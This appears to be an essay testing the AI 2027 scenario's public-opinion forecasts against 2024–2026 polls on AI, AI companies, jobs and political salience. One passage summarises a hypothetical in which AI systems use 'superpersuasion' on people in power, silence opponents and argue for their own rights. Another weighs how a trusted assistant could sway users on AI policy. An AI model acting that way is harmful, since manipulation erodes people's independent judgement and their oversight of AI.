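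Young people have also soured on AI, although they use it more than older people do. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) cites a Gallup survey of Generation Z, released in March 2026, in which the share who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports that worry is still rising and excitement falling among adults under 30. AI 2027 predicts that the people who befriend AI will be mostly young. That may be right, but so far young people as a group are not warming to the industry.

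Outside the United States, people are often more positive. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) compares Pew's American results with surveys in 24 other countries and finds less concern in many of them. Worldwide, the share of people who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford University figures cited by Axios. American opinion was getting worse over the same period.

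This is hard to explain if people turn against AI simply because they have seen more of it, since people in other countries have had many of the same chatbots for about as long as Americans. Something more local must matter too, perhaps domestic politics, trust in big companies or how people expect the gains to be shared. AI 2027's approval figures cover only Americans, and a government or company facing hostile voters in Ohio could find a much warmer public abroad.

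### Opinion of the companies

Journalists sometimes report ratings of AI as ratings of the AI industry. The New Republic, for example, called AI an industry less popular than Donald Trump or ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. AI did have a lower net rating than ICE in the NBC News poll, but the poll asked voters about AI rather than the industry.

Questions about who should write the rules come closer to measuring trust in the industry. In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked whether the government or AI companies should lead on safety standards. Respondents chose the government by 62% to 24%, with similar majorities in both parties. Distrust is probably part of the reason, but people can want outside rules for an industry they like, as most do for airlines.

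Reputations also vary widely within the industry. In the 2024 reputation rankings described by Axios (2024), Americans trusted Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI more than Meta, X and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. At that point, the companies leading the AI boom had largely avoided the poor reputation of social media companies.

A few weeks after AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's approval rating was "already -24", without naming the poll. That figure would put OpenAI two-thirds of the way to the −35% that AI 2027 gives its fictional company, OpenBrain, more than two years later.

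One possible source is the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of 1,089 registered voters, run on 18 May 2024, in which 52% had an unfavourable opinion of OpenAI. The institute's announcement doesn't give the favourable share. If it was 28%, the net rating would be −24 and a fifth of voters would have had no opinion, which is plausible, but the match remains a guess.

If the guess is right, the figure was a poor starting point. The voters had just watched demonstrations of GPT-4o, a new OpenAI model, and 57% said they were worried by them. The institute had also told them that OpenAI had disbanded its long-term safety team, and that the team's departing leader complained of being denied resources. Almost half said this news had lowered their opinion of the company. The poll therefore measured how people reacted to a week of bad news about OpenAI, which most had probably heard little about beforehand.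 In the same survey, 54% viewed Microsoft favourably and 61% Google.

YouGov, which polls the public on thousands of brands and people, got a very different result at about the time Kokotajlo and colleagues were writing. YouGov's *OpenAI* page shows that 35% of Americans liked the company, 19% disliked it, 21% were neutral and the remaining quarter had not heard of it. The net rating was therefore +16, or 40 points above −24. A survey that offers a neutral answer and doesn't begin with alarming news will find fewer critics. Both figures could be sound measurements, but only YouGov's measures what people thought of OpenAI before being told about it.

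These polls include no exact 2026 equivalent of the −24 figure. The NBC rating of −20 is the closest in size, but it's for AI in general. YouGov's index of AI brands is the closest in subject, and it covers people who have heard of each brand. ChatGPT scores 22.4 for general likability and Anthropic's Claude 15.2, against an average of 10.4 for AI brands. YouGov also found that British consumers rate ChatGPT above the average AI brand on almost every measure. These are opinions of products, though, and someone can like ChatGPT while disapproving of how OpenAI behaves.

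OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to be less popular than the company or its chatbot. Only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of him in June 2025, according to the *National CEO Poll* (2025) by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies. In the same poll, 22% had a favourable opinion of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and 67% had an unfavourable one. Many of those critics presumably use Amazon's services, so a founder can evidently be very unpopular for years without customers leaving.

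YouGov found that 35% of Americans supported OpenAI, 19% opposed it, and 46% were neutral or unaware. AI 2027's OpenBrain has 25% for, 60% against and 15% unsure. To reach that position, OpenAI would have to lose 10 points of support and gain 41 points of opposition, at least 31 of them from people who had been neutral or unaware. AI 2027's forecast is therefore mostly a claim about people who haven't yet made up their minds. It will do well if they come to see OpenAI as they see AI, but it could fail badly if they judge the company by ChatGPT.

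### Could people warm to AI companies?

Max Harms expects AI companies to become popular, though he does not admire what they are doing. His commentary, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. He broadly agrees with the scenario about where the race leads, but he was confused by how low OpenBrain's approval was at the end of 2027, since he expected both the companies and their models to be better at public relations.

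In Harms's version of 2027, most people never take AI seriously enough to be very angry. The best models cost thousands of dollars a month to run at full strength, so the public sees only demonstrations. Some of these are impressive but might be fake, and others show how stupid the models still are. When the leak comes in October, OpenBrain's press office plays it down and many respectable people decide the *New York Times* is exaggerating. AI 2027 treats it as a turning point when 20% of Americans name AI as the top problem, but Harms points out that the other 80% do not.

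Meanwhile, people become attached to AI systems. Some have AI partners, older agents describe themselves to users as persons, and Harms thinks a good part of the public may come to believe that AI systems deserve rights. In 2028, much more capable systems use superpersuasion, especially on people in power. Opponents of AI become a minority and then fall silent for fear of being shunned. By this point OpenBrain has a positive approval rating, and most people see AI as extremely important and more as "a solution" than "a problem". If the silent opponents also hid their views from pollsters, the polls would overstate approval.

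Kokotajlo and colleagues answered by citing the −24 figure and predicting that it would "only get worse as people start losing jobs." This addresses the point about public relations but not those about companions or superpersuasion, on which the two sides are closer than they appear. In AI 2027's race ending, even suspicious people often mellow in 2028 after talking to the AI. Harms differs mainly in expecting better public relations to work before then, and in expecting the company's approval rating to turn positive.

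Since that exchange, the direction of public opinion has so far matched the view of Kokotajlo and colleagues better than that of Harms. Americans have become more negative about AI on most measures, and their views have not yet started to recover. The differences between parties fit Kokotajlo and colleagues' explanation, fear for jobs, less well. Republicans can lose their jobs to AI as easily as Democrats can, so if that fear were driving the decline, Republicans should have become more negative too, but their views barely changed in the AI Policy Institute's polls. Harms had also complained that AI 2027's election campaign was implausibly free of partisan conflict, and the polls are starting to support him on that point.

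#### Better public relations

AI companies have caused some of the disapproval themselves. The New Republic argues that AI executives have spent years alternating between saying that AI might exterminate humanity and saying that it will take people's jobs. Both messages may excite investors, but they offer little to someone worried about rent. Fortune (2026) likewise attributes some of the backlash to industry leaders' statements about white-collar work. Companies can change what they say, and several have begun to, so Harms could still be right about public relations even though events in the first year and a half did not match his prediction.

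His best evidence is the early history of ChatGPT. Global Strategy Group found that between 2023 and 2024 the share of voters with a favourable opinion of ChatGPT rose from 18% to 35%, the share who couldn't rate it fell from 55% to 40%, and its net rating rose from −9 to +10. As people got to know the product, most of those who formed an opinion formed a good one. But AI's net rating went from +4 to +3 over the same year, so the goodwill toward ChatGPT did not extend to the technology. A company hoping to become popular would need that goodwill to spread further than it did then.

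#### Friends and partners

Only a minority of American adults use AI for companionship, but experts expect steady growth. In the February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults behind Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), one in ten used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer used them for companionship. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the median forecast from 339 specialists was that AI would provide daily companionship for 15% of American adults by 2030, about 2.5 times the level at the time, which implies a starting point of around 6%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives expert forecasts of 10% by 2027 and 30% by 2040, while the public expected 20% by 2040.

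Daily companionship differs from the close friendship with an AI that AI 2027 expects 10% of Americans to feel by mid-2027. Some people may use a companion app every day without calling it a friend, and others may feel close to an ordinary assistant. But the 10% figure is well within the range that experts consider likely, and it may be one of the scenario's safer predictions.

Each 1% of the population that switches from disapproving to approving of a company adds two points to its net approval, so 17.5% of Americans would have to switch to bring OpenBrain from −35% to zero. The most generous assumption for Harms is that everyone with an AI friend or companion used to disapprove of the company and now approves. Even then, these friendships could account for the whole rise only if at least 17.5% of Americans had an AI friend or companion.

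| Share of adults attached to an AI | Best possible net approval, starting from −35% |
|---|---|
| 6% (the level implied for 2025) | −23% |
| 10% (AI 2027's figure, and the expert forecast for 2027) | −15% |
| 15% (expert forecast for 2030) | −5% |
| 30% (expert forecast for 2040) | +25% |

The real effect would be smaller, because many people who befriend an AI presumably liked the company already. If these forecasts are right, attachment alone wouldn't make a company like OpenBrain popular before the 2030s. But the experts were not assuming an intelligence explosion in 2027, which could produce more charming systems that attract friends faster.

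AI companions may also reduce support for the companies among people who don't use them. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), conducted that February for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, found that 39% of registered voters were very concerned about chatbots designed to form romantic relationships with users. Another 24% were somewhat concerned, and 15% were not concerned at all. Pew has found that 66% of Americans think AI should play no role even in judging whether two people could fall in love. If a few million people had AI partners, their parents could become more alarmed by the product even as the users came to love it more.

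In spring 2025, Americans told YouGov by 48% to 21% that AI systems should have no legal rights or protections even if they became conscious, though they favoured being polite to chatbots by 46% to 26%. Harms's prediction about rights concerns systems that argue for their own rights, which few people had encountered by then, but it would still require a large shift in opinion in a short time.

#### Superpersuasion

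Opinion polls from 2026 can't show whether a far more capable AI could persuade a hostile public to change its mind. Americans use chatbots much more than they did in 2024 and are no less worried about AI. This is only weak evidence, because helping someone with a spreadsheet is different from trying to change their opinion of the company that made the chatbot.

Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, hosts of the podcast Risky Business, disagreed about how well people would resist manipulation. Silver, a forecaster and poker player, argued that good players learn not to let opponents manipulate them, and that people can often spot manipulators in ordinary life too. Konnikova, who has also played professionally, replied that this is easy in poker because everyone knows the others are trying to beat them. Elsewhere, she said, people have to stay open to offers that would benefit both sides, and a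 manipulator can pretend to be making one. Silver gave Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, as an example of a man too obviously slick to fool anyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that Newsom was a leading contender for the next Democratic presidential nomination.

Konnikova's point seems stronger for AI. A useful assistant earns trust by being right about hundreds of small things, and its users would have little reason to become suspicious when the conversation turned to AI policy. But people already suspect the companies' motives, which is closer to being at a poker table. The argument may depend on whether people see the assistant as their own adviser or as an employee of OpenBrain.

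### Using AI without approving of it

People can use AI without approving of it or expecting it to benefit them. More than a billion people now use AI. Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, and that about a quarter used them every day. Yet more adults in the same survey expected AI to affect them badly than expected it to affect them well.

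Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Only 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned in June 2026. Even if all of them used chatbots, about 41% of adults, or roughly four users in five, would still be users who aren't mainly excited. The totals provide only a low minimum for the number of users who are mainly worried. If every non-user were among the worried 52%, only about 2% of adults would be worried users. The true figure must be higher, since young people are both among the heaviest users and increasingly angry, but we can't tell from the totals how much higher.

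Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described a "dual sentiment" in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025. About three-quarters of Americans were willing to let AI help with everyday tasks, but many of them had lasting worries about its effect on society. Most respondents who took a side thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and forming meaningful relationships. One schoolteacher feared that children would hand difficult thinking to AI and never experience the struggle of real learning, a worry that a teacher could hold while using a chatbot to plan lessons every week.

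People also use things because others do, and in those cases wider use can increase resentment. A student who thinks AI-written essays are ruining a course may still sign up because classmates all get better marks with AI. The student may resent having to, yet appear in the company's figures as a satisfied customer. Workers can face similar pressure. In Pew's February survey, 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for their tasks, and some of them probably felt they had little choice.

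Yam thought this lack of choice was one reason AI has had a colder welcome than the internet. In 1999, about 40% of Americans were online, and 62% told Pew that they liked having access to so much information. Some worried about privacy or complained about slow connections, but there was no comparable anxiety about what the internet would do to humanity. People chose to go online in 1999, but many can't tell when they are dealing with AI, and no one can opt out of being replaced by it. People had also seen AI threaten humanity in *The Terminator*, while Yam remarked that no feature film had portrayed smartphones as sinister.

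Opinion also depends on what AI is used for. Pew found that 70% of Americans were happy for AI to search for financial crimes, while 73% wanted it to play no part in advising people about faith in God. In figures collected by Stanford HAI, 44% of the public expected AI to be good for medical care, but only 21% expected it to be good for the economy. A single approval rating averages these judgements, so it can fall because people are thinking about different uses, even if their view of each use stays the same.

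In April 2025, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University (2025) concluded from its poll that people with higher incomes tend to see AI as a benefit, and that Americans were divided partly by who stands to gain or lose from it. Someone who uses a free chatbot to write a complaint to their landlord benefits a little, but may still expect most of the money to go to people who are already rich.

Americans often express both hope and concern about AI when pollsters let them answer freely. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 adults in March and April 2026. Respondents were using AI and could see its potential, but concern was widespread. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found big increases in both use and self-reported knowledge of AI across demographic groups. If familiarity were enough to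 make people warm to AI, American opinion should have started to improve by now.

Public opinion could still warm if AI settles into a modest role. Yam compared AI with the calculator, once blamed for making students lazy and now standard in advanced mathematics classes. Wiblin expected many of the worries to recede if AI remained an assistant that helps people do more, but to persist if it kept improving until nobody was sure what humans were needed for. AI 2027 describes the second possibility, in which the public encounters a cheap AI remote worker that outperforms a typical OpenBrain employee.

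## Fear of losing work

In AI 2027 and most of the later stories, the public is hostile mainly because AI systems learn to do people's work. People lose their jobs or expect to, blame the companies that built the systems, and demand that politicians act. None of these steps necessarily follows from the one before. People can fear for jobs that turn out to be safe, and those who do lose work to AI may blame an employer, the president or foreigners before an AI company.

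### How many jobs AI takes in AI 2027

By late 2026 in the story, AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches. Junior programmers struggle, while people who know how to manage and check teams of AIs earn a great deal. By October 2027, AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year and economists still disagree about the effects.

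Those two figures are compatible only if most of the displaced people find something else to do. How many must do so depends on what counts as a remote job, which Kokotajlo and colleagues don't define. The table assumes 160 million jobs and a labour force of 170 million, roughly the American totals, so one percentage point of unemployment is 1.7 million people.

| Share of jobs that count as remote | Jobs that AI does | Displaced people who must find other work or stop looking |
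|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 million | 2.3 million (58%) |
| 20% | 8.0 million | 6.3 million (79%) |
| 37% | 14.8 million | 13.1 million (89%) |

*How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, estimates that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home. The comparison with unemployment is rough because AI takes over a quarter of remote jobs during about three years, while the rise in unemployment covers only one, and some companies will have used AI instead of filling a vacancy. But under any of these definitions, AI 2027 assumes that the economy quickly absorbs most of the displaced workers. If it doesn't, both the job losses and the anger could be larger than in the story.

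### The labour market at the end of 2026

The American unemployment rate was 4.3% in March 2026, according to Kornbluh and Rodney (2026) in *Milken-Harris Poll*. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the rate had fallen to 4% by November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and economists had expected them to add 90,000. The unemployment rate and the job count come from different surveys, and the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it can fall while jobs disappear. Still, nothing like the story's one-point rise has begun, and by the capability clock it isn't due until 2028.

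*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American workplaces now use AI. This is a much weaker measure than AI 2027's quarter of remote jobs, because the survey counts any business that uses AI in any function. An office where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as a call centre that has replaced its staff. Use is highest in computing and publishing, at more than 60% of establishments.

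Goldman Sachs economists see some damage, mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Outside manufacturing, payrolls have grown more slowly in the sectors that use AI most. In June 2026, the bank estimated that AI was removing a net 11,000 jobs a month from the industries it affects. At that pace, AI would remove about 130,000 jobs in a year, or fewer than one in a thousand American jobs.

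Studies of whole economies have mostly found no effect. Researchers from Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale, two American policy research centres, found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Large-scale automation by AI should have reduced the number of people working in the occupations most at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no clear link between AI and total employment. But a national average can easily hide a large effect on a small group, and the best evidence of harm concerns such a group.

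### Young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for millions of American workers, up to June 2026, from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. It compares employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI within each age group. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers was 16% in an earlier version of the study, and it has widened steadily since the researchers first documented it in August 2025.

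The 19% gap compares exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so it isn't the share of young workers whom employers dismissed. If employment in the less exposed jobs grew by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean that the exposed jobs shrank by about 11%, since 1.10 × 0.81 is 0.89. The effect on the national total would be small. If two million young people would otherwise have held exposed jobs, an invented figure, the gap would amount to 380,000 jobs, or about 0.24% of American employment. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors therefore found no economy-wide displacement either, and their results don't contradict the Yale and Danish ones.

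Fortune (2026) says the first version of the study drew immediate objections. Critics mostly accept that young people are having trouble but doubt that AI is the reason. The paper *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) puts the start of the decline before November 2022, too early for many employers to have been replacing workers with chatbots. Interest rates were rising in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

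*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) discusses another objection, that a general hiring slowdown affects the young most. About a quarter of the youngest age group turns 26 and leaves it each year, so if companies stopped hiring, the group would be empty within four years without a single layoff. Comparing young workers in exposed jobs with those in other jobs removes the effect of a slowdown that hits everyone equally, but not of one that hits software and office work harder.

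Chandar, one of the three authors, also compared exposed and unexposed occupations in the government's monthly household survey and found no systematic differences. That survey is far smaller than ADP's records, so it could easily miss a change among a few million young people. The gap also kept widening in 2025 and 2026, which is hard to explain by a shock in 2022. AI has probably caused part of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

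Companies' behaviour fits this reading. In American firms that adopted AI, junior employment fell relative to senior employment, mainly because they hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. British firms highly exposed to AI have also slowed hiring, particularly for junior posts. After ChatGPT came out, demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24%.

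AI 2027's forecast for late 2026 has held up well. Young people in jobs exposed to AI are struggling, experienced workers are mostly fine, and some people with AI skills are in greater demand. The forecast's word "turmoil" is vague enough to make the prediction hard to disprove, but in April 2025 it was not obvious that the harm would fall on junior rather than senior workers.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

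People are more likely to hear about layoffs than about a hiring slowdown, which is hard to see from outside. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts American employers announce and records the reasons they give. The table combines its figures from several reports, including CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

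| Period | Cuts that employers attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | Under 5% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | About 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | About 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers have attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI since Challenger began tracking AI as a reason in 2023. Goldman Sachs arrived at a similar figure, 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so Challenger's total equals about one job in 750 over nearly four years.

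The attributions should be treated with caution because the swings between May, October and November are too large to reflect changes in AI's ability to replace workers. A few large companies can account for most of a month's total. Executives also choose which reason to give, and they may prefer to blame AI because it makes a company look modern, whereas blaming weak sales may frighten investors. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count relies on employers' stated reasons and doesn't independently measure why they cut jobs. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, told the magazine that the firm's data showed no mass replacement of workers by AI.

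Total announced cuts have also fallen, from 1,170,821 in the first eleven months of 2025 to 692,510 in the same period of 2026. More than half of the drop came from government, where cuts fell by 92%, while technology companies announced 16% more cuts than the year before (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The overall fall is therefore little help in judging whether AI is causing job cuts or companies are citing it for cuts they would have made anyway.

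AI can also cause a layoff without doing the worker's job. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts these layoffs, has suggested that companies are moving money from salaries to AI even where the software hasn't replaced anyone. This is plausible, since Goldman Sachs puts worldwide AI-related capital spending at more than $1 trillion in 2026. An economist measuring what AI can do would be wrong to count such a layoff as evidence, but the dismissed worker would probably be at least as angry as one whose job AI could actually do.

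The count also leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. According to the research on young workers, much of the harm occurs in these ways. The attributions probably exaggerate AI's role in mass layoffs and understate its role elsewhere.

The reason a company gives for layoffs may affect public opinion more than the true one. Someone who reads that a company has replaced 5,000 people with AI cannot check the claim and has little reason to doubt a company that admits it. In November, a wider range of industries gave AI as a reason. Andy Challenger said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing it and tying it to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, partly through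 automation. If this continues, people with no ties to the software industry will know someone whose employer blamed AI for layoffs.

AI has also created work. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, more than all the layoffs that companies have blamed on AI. But these jobs end when the building is finished, and few graphic designers can quickly retrain as electricians or move to rural Louisiana. As in the scenarios, people who lose work have good reason to be angry even if total employment looks healthy.

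### Fear for oneself and fear for the country

The American public is much more worried than AI experts about AI causing job losses. In 2024 Pew Research Center surveys, 56% of American adults were highly concerned about this, compared with 25% of AI experts (discussed by Wiblin and Pew's Eileen Yam). The experts know more about the technology, but many earn their living from it, and they may be generalising from a profession that was doing very well.

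Most people fear for the country more than for themselves. In the same surveys, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years. Pew's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use in the Workplace* (2025) reported that only 32% of workers surveyed in October 2024 expected fewer opportunities for themselves in the long run, while 6% expected more. The questions and samples differ, so the 32-point gap isn't exact, but it's too wide for wording alone to explain.

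In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The question was about people in general, so the result doesn't show that seven in ten workers expect to lose their own jobs, though headlines sometimes give that impression.

Fear for the country can still affect how people vote. The political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found in *Sociotropic Politics* (1981) that American voters responded more to their view of the national economy than to their own finances. Protesting or striking takes more effort than voting, and people seem more likely to do it when they expect to lose their own jobs. A march of 10,000 people, like the one in AI 2027, requires only a tiny share of the population to expect that.

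The fear came well before the measured job losses. More than half of adults were already highly concerned by the end of 2024, when employers had attributed only about 17,000 cuts to AI (a figure derived by subtraction). That concern may have been reasonable, since people were answering a question about the future and most had recently seen a chatbot write a passable essay. So far the public has behaved more like the one in AI 2027 than the one in Citrini's memo, where the anger follows mass unemployment.

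Reassuring statistics would probably do little to reduce the fear. David Shor's polling firm, Blue Rose Research, tested messages about AI on voters before the 2026 midterm elections. The claim that AI won't cause widespread job losses had a net trust rating of −41, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. The claim that AI will raise productivity and benefit everyone was rated −20. Nearly four in five respondents were concerned that young people were finding fewer job openings because of AI, and this worry has the best evidence behind it.

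There is some optimism about work, however. In a poll by the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, and the pollster Harris, 69% believed that AI can create more opportunity than it eliminates. But only 27% of workers expected to be better off in five years, compared with 68% of business leaders. Many workers apparently think the opportunities will go to other people.

### Whom people blame

The scenarios depend on people holding AI companies responsible, and the evidence for this is weaker than for fear. In the Blue Rose poll, 55% agreed that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates. About half as many supported letting them earn whatever the free market allows. But the first statement combines a limit on profits with liability for lost jobs, so a respondent who wanted only one of the two might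 still have chosen it. Its wording also presupposes that AI eliminates jobs.

Earlier research suggests that people often blame something else when technology eliminates jobs. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik gave people accounts of a factory layoff that differed only in the cause. Some read that the owners had moved production abroad, others that new technology had made the workers unnecessary. The accounts of production moving abroad increased support for import limits the most, but those about technology increased it too, even though import limits would not stop machines from replacing workers.

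A similar result for AI would count against AI 2027, in which people blame the big technology companies. A dismissed insurance clerk could instead blame the insurer, the government or cheap labour overseas. OpenBrain's net approval of −35% would then be too low, even if the forecast of job losses were correct. Opinion of AI also differs by party in ways that fear for jobs alone doesn't explain, which suggests that people take some of their ideas about blame from politicians.

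People who lose work to AI may well blame the companies that make it. In the twentieth century, a worker who lost a job to a machine rarely knew who had made it. AI companies, by contrast, are famous, their products carry their names, and their executives have predicted large losses of white-collar jobs. Employers who publicly attribute layoffs to AI help workers connect their job losses to these companies. It is hard to tell how strong that connection has become, because polls seldom ask people who have lost work to AI whom they hold responsible.

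### What people want done

Americans mostly ask for help finding new work. In the Milken-Harris poll, 80% wanted the government to start preparing programmes now to help workers through the transition, and 68% felt they were facing it entirely alone. Kornbluh and Rodney, who work for the two organisations behind the poll, report that people wanted support with changing jobs rather than payments to stay out of work. Respondents backed wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. They also supported free training at community colleges, advance notice of layoffs and partnerships between government and business.

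Agreeing that the government should prepare requires no trade-off, so the 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Blue Rose Research asked voters to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for American companies to stay ahead of the world, even if those companies profited while eliminating jobs. Nearly 60% chose help for workers, including 67% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and half of Donald Trump's. The wording was rather slanted, and a neutral description of the incentives would presumably have narrowed the gap.

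These demands are close to what the White House offers in AI 2027's August 2027, when it tries to placate the public with job training and unemployment insurance. They are further from the large dividend in Plan A, at least while most people still expect to work. They give only limited support to the story's legislators who want to stop AI because of job losses, since most people in the Milken-Harris poll wanted a plan for living with the technology.

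### Would training and benefits calm people?

The best-studied job shock of recent decades is the rise of Chinese imports, which closed many American factories after 1990. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared areas whose industries competed directly with Chinese goods to areas that made other things. They estimated that these imports caused about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Government payments to the affected areas rose, but by much less than earnings fell.

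The political effects were large and differed between places. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2016, places exposed to Chinese competition became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Exposed areas with white majorities moved towards conservative Republicans, while exposed majority-minority areas moved towards liberal Democrats. *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), by Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, found that harder-hit regions of Western Europe gave more votes to nationalist parties. These findings are a reasonable precedent for the populists on both left and right in AI 2027.

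Compensation may reduce voters' anger over lost jobs. Yotam Margalit's *Costly Jobs* (2011) used records of layoffs at individual American workplaces to measure how job losses affected the president's share of the vote. Voters punished the president more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for jobs lost for other reasons. Between 2000 and 2004, however, the punishment was milder where the government had approved more of the affected workers for special training and income support.

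Margalit's result is the closest thing to a test of AI 2027's assumption, and it is somewhat encouraging for the White House in the story. The help reduced the president's loss of votes but did not eliminate it. Places that got more workers approved may also have had stronger unions or more competent officials, which could have affected the vote in other ways. Margalit also measured votes for a president, not approval of the companies that caused the job losses, so a voter might forgive the government for AI and still dislike OpenBrain.

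Training and benefits also come too late to calm most of the fear, because they go to people who have already lost their jobs, and most of those who are afraid today are still working. A promise of help might reassure them if they believed it, but nearly four in five respondents to the Blue Rose poll were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI. The shock from Chinese imports took years to change American politics, whereas in AI 2027 the October backlash comes only about two months after the White House's measures, which is hardly enough time for even a well-designed training course to produce its first graduates.

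Unemployment insurance is especially ill-suited to the harm researchers have found. Americans generally qualify only if they have recently held a job and lost it through no fault of their own. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job as a programmer receives nothing, and neither do many of the freelance writers and translators who have lost work. Kornbluh and Rodney argue that the system was built for factory workers with short gaps between long jobs. They add that if AI moves income from wages to profits, the government will lose some of the tax revenue it needs to pay for a better system.

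In AI 2027's race ending, the government supports displaced workers so generously that they are happy to be replaced. In the research on trade, no government came close to replacing what people had lost. The government in the story can afford to do so because AI makes the economy grow extraordinarily fast. If the layoffs come before the growth, voters will be judging support much closer to the training schemes of the early 2000s.

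## How high AI ranks among people's concerns

A vote is one choice that covers dozens of issues, so dislike of AI rarely decides it unless the voter cares about AI more than most other issues and sees a difference between the candidates on it. Most Americans don't yet rank AI that high or see such a difference.

In July 2026, the Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named an economic issue, 9% government ethics and reform, 7% immigration and 5% healthcare. AI was not among the answers given by at least 4% of voters.

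A voter who did put AI first would struggle to choose a party on that basis. In the same survey, 22% of adults agreed with the Democrats on AI, 23% with the Republicans and 51% with neither. That was the highest figure for "neither" among the twelve subjects covered. The next highest was 33%, on the budget deficit.

### Gallup's monthly question

AI 2027 measures salience with a question Gallup asks Americans every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" For the July 2026 poll, Gallup (2026) telephoned a random national sample of 1,200 adults, at least 80% of them on mobile phones. It weighted the answers to match the population in age, education, party identification and several other characteristics. Gallup sorts the open-ended answers into nearly fifty categories.

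The July percentages add up to 133% because Gallup counts every problem a person names, and people gave about 1.3 answers on average. Each category's percentage is the share of people who mentioned that problem, so someone who says "inflation and immigration" counts towards both.

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category called artificial intelligence. The closest, "Advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1% in August and September 2026. From November 2025 to July 2026, it reached 1% only in December and April and was below 0.5% in the other months.

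Gallup's table doesn't show which category answers about AI fall into. Someone who just says "AI" is probably counted under technology, but "AI is taking our jobs" could be counted under unemployment, and a less common worry could be counted under "other non-economic". In September these three categories were at 1%, 1% and 5%, so even if every answer in them had been about AI, the total would have been only about 7%. The real figure must be much lower, since people were naming unemployment and many other problems long before chatbots existed. The best guess is 1%, or slightly more.

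### The forecast of 4%

A few weeks after AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues stood by their claim that only 4% of people would name AI in this poll in 2027. The main text of the story's 2027 chapters gives only one figure, 20% in October. The 4% figure may come from the small charts beside each chapter, which track the state of the world as the story goes on.

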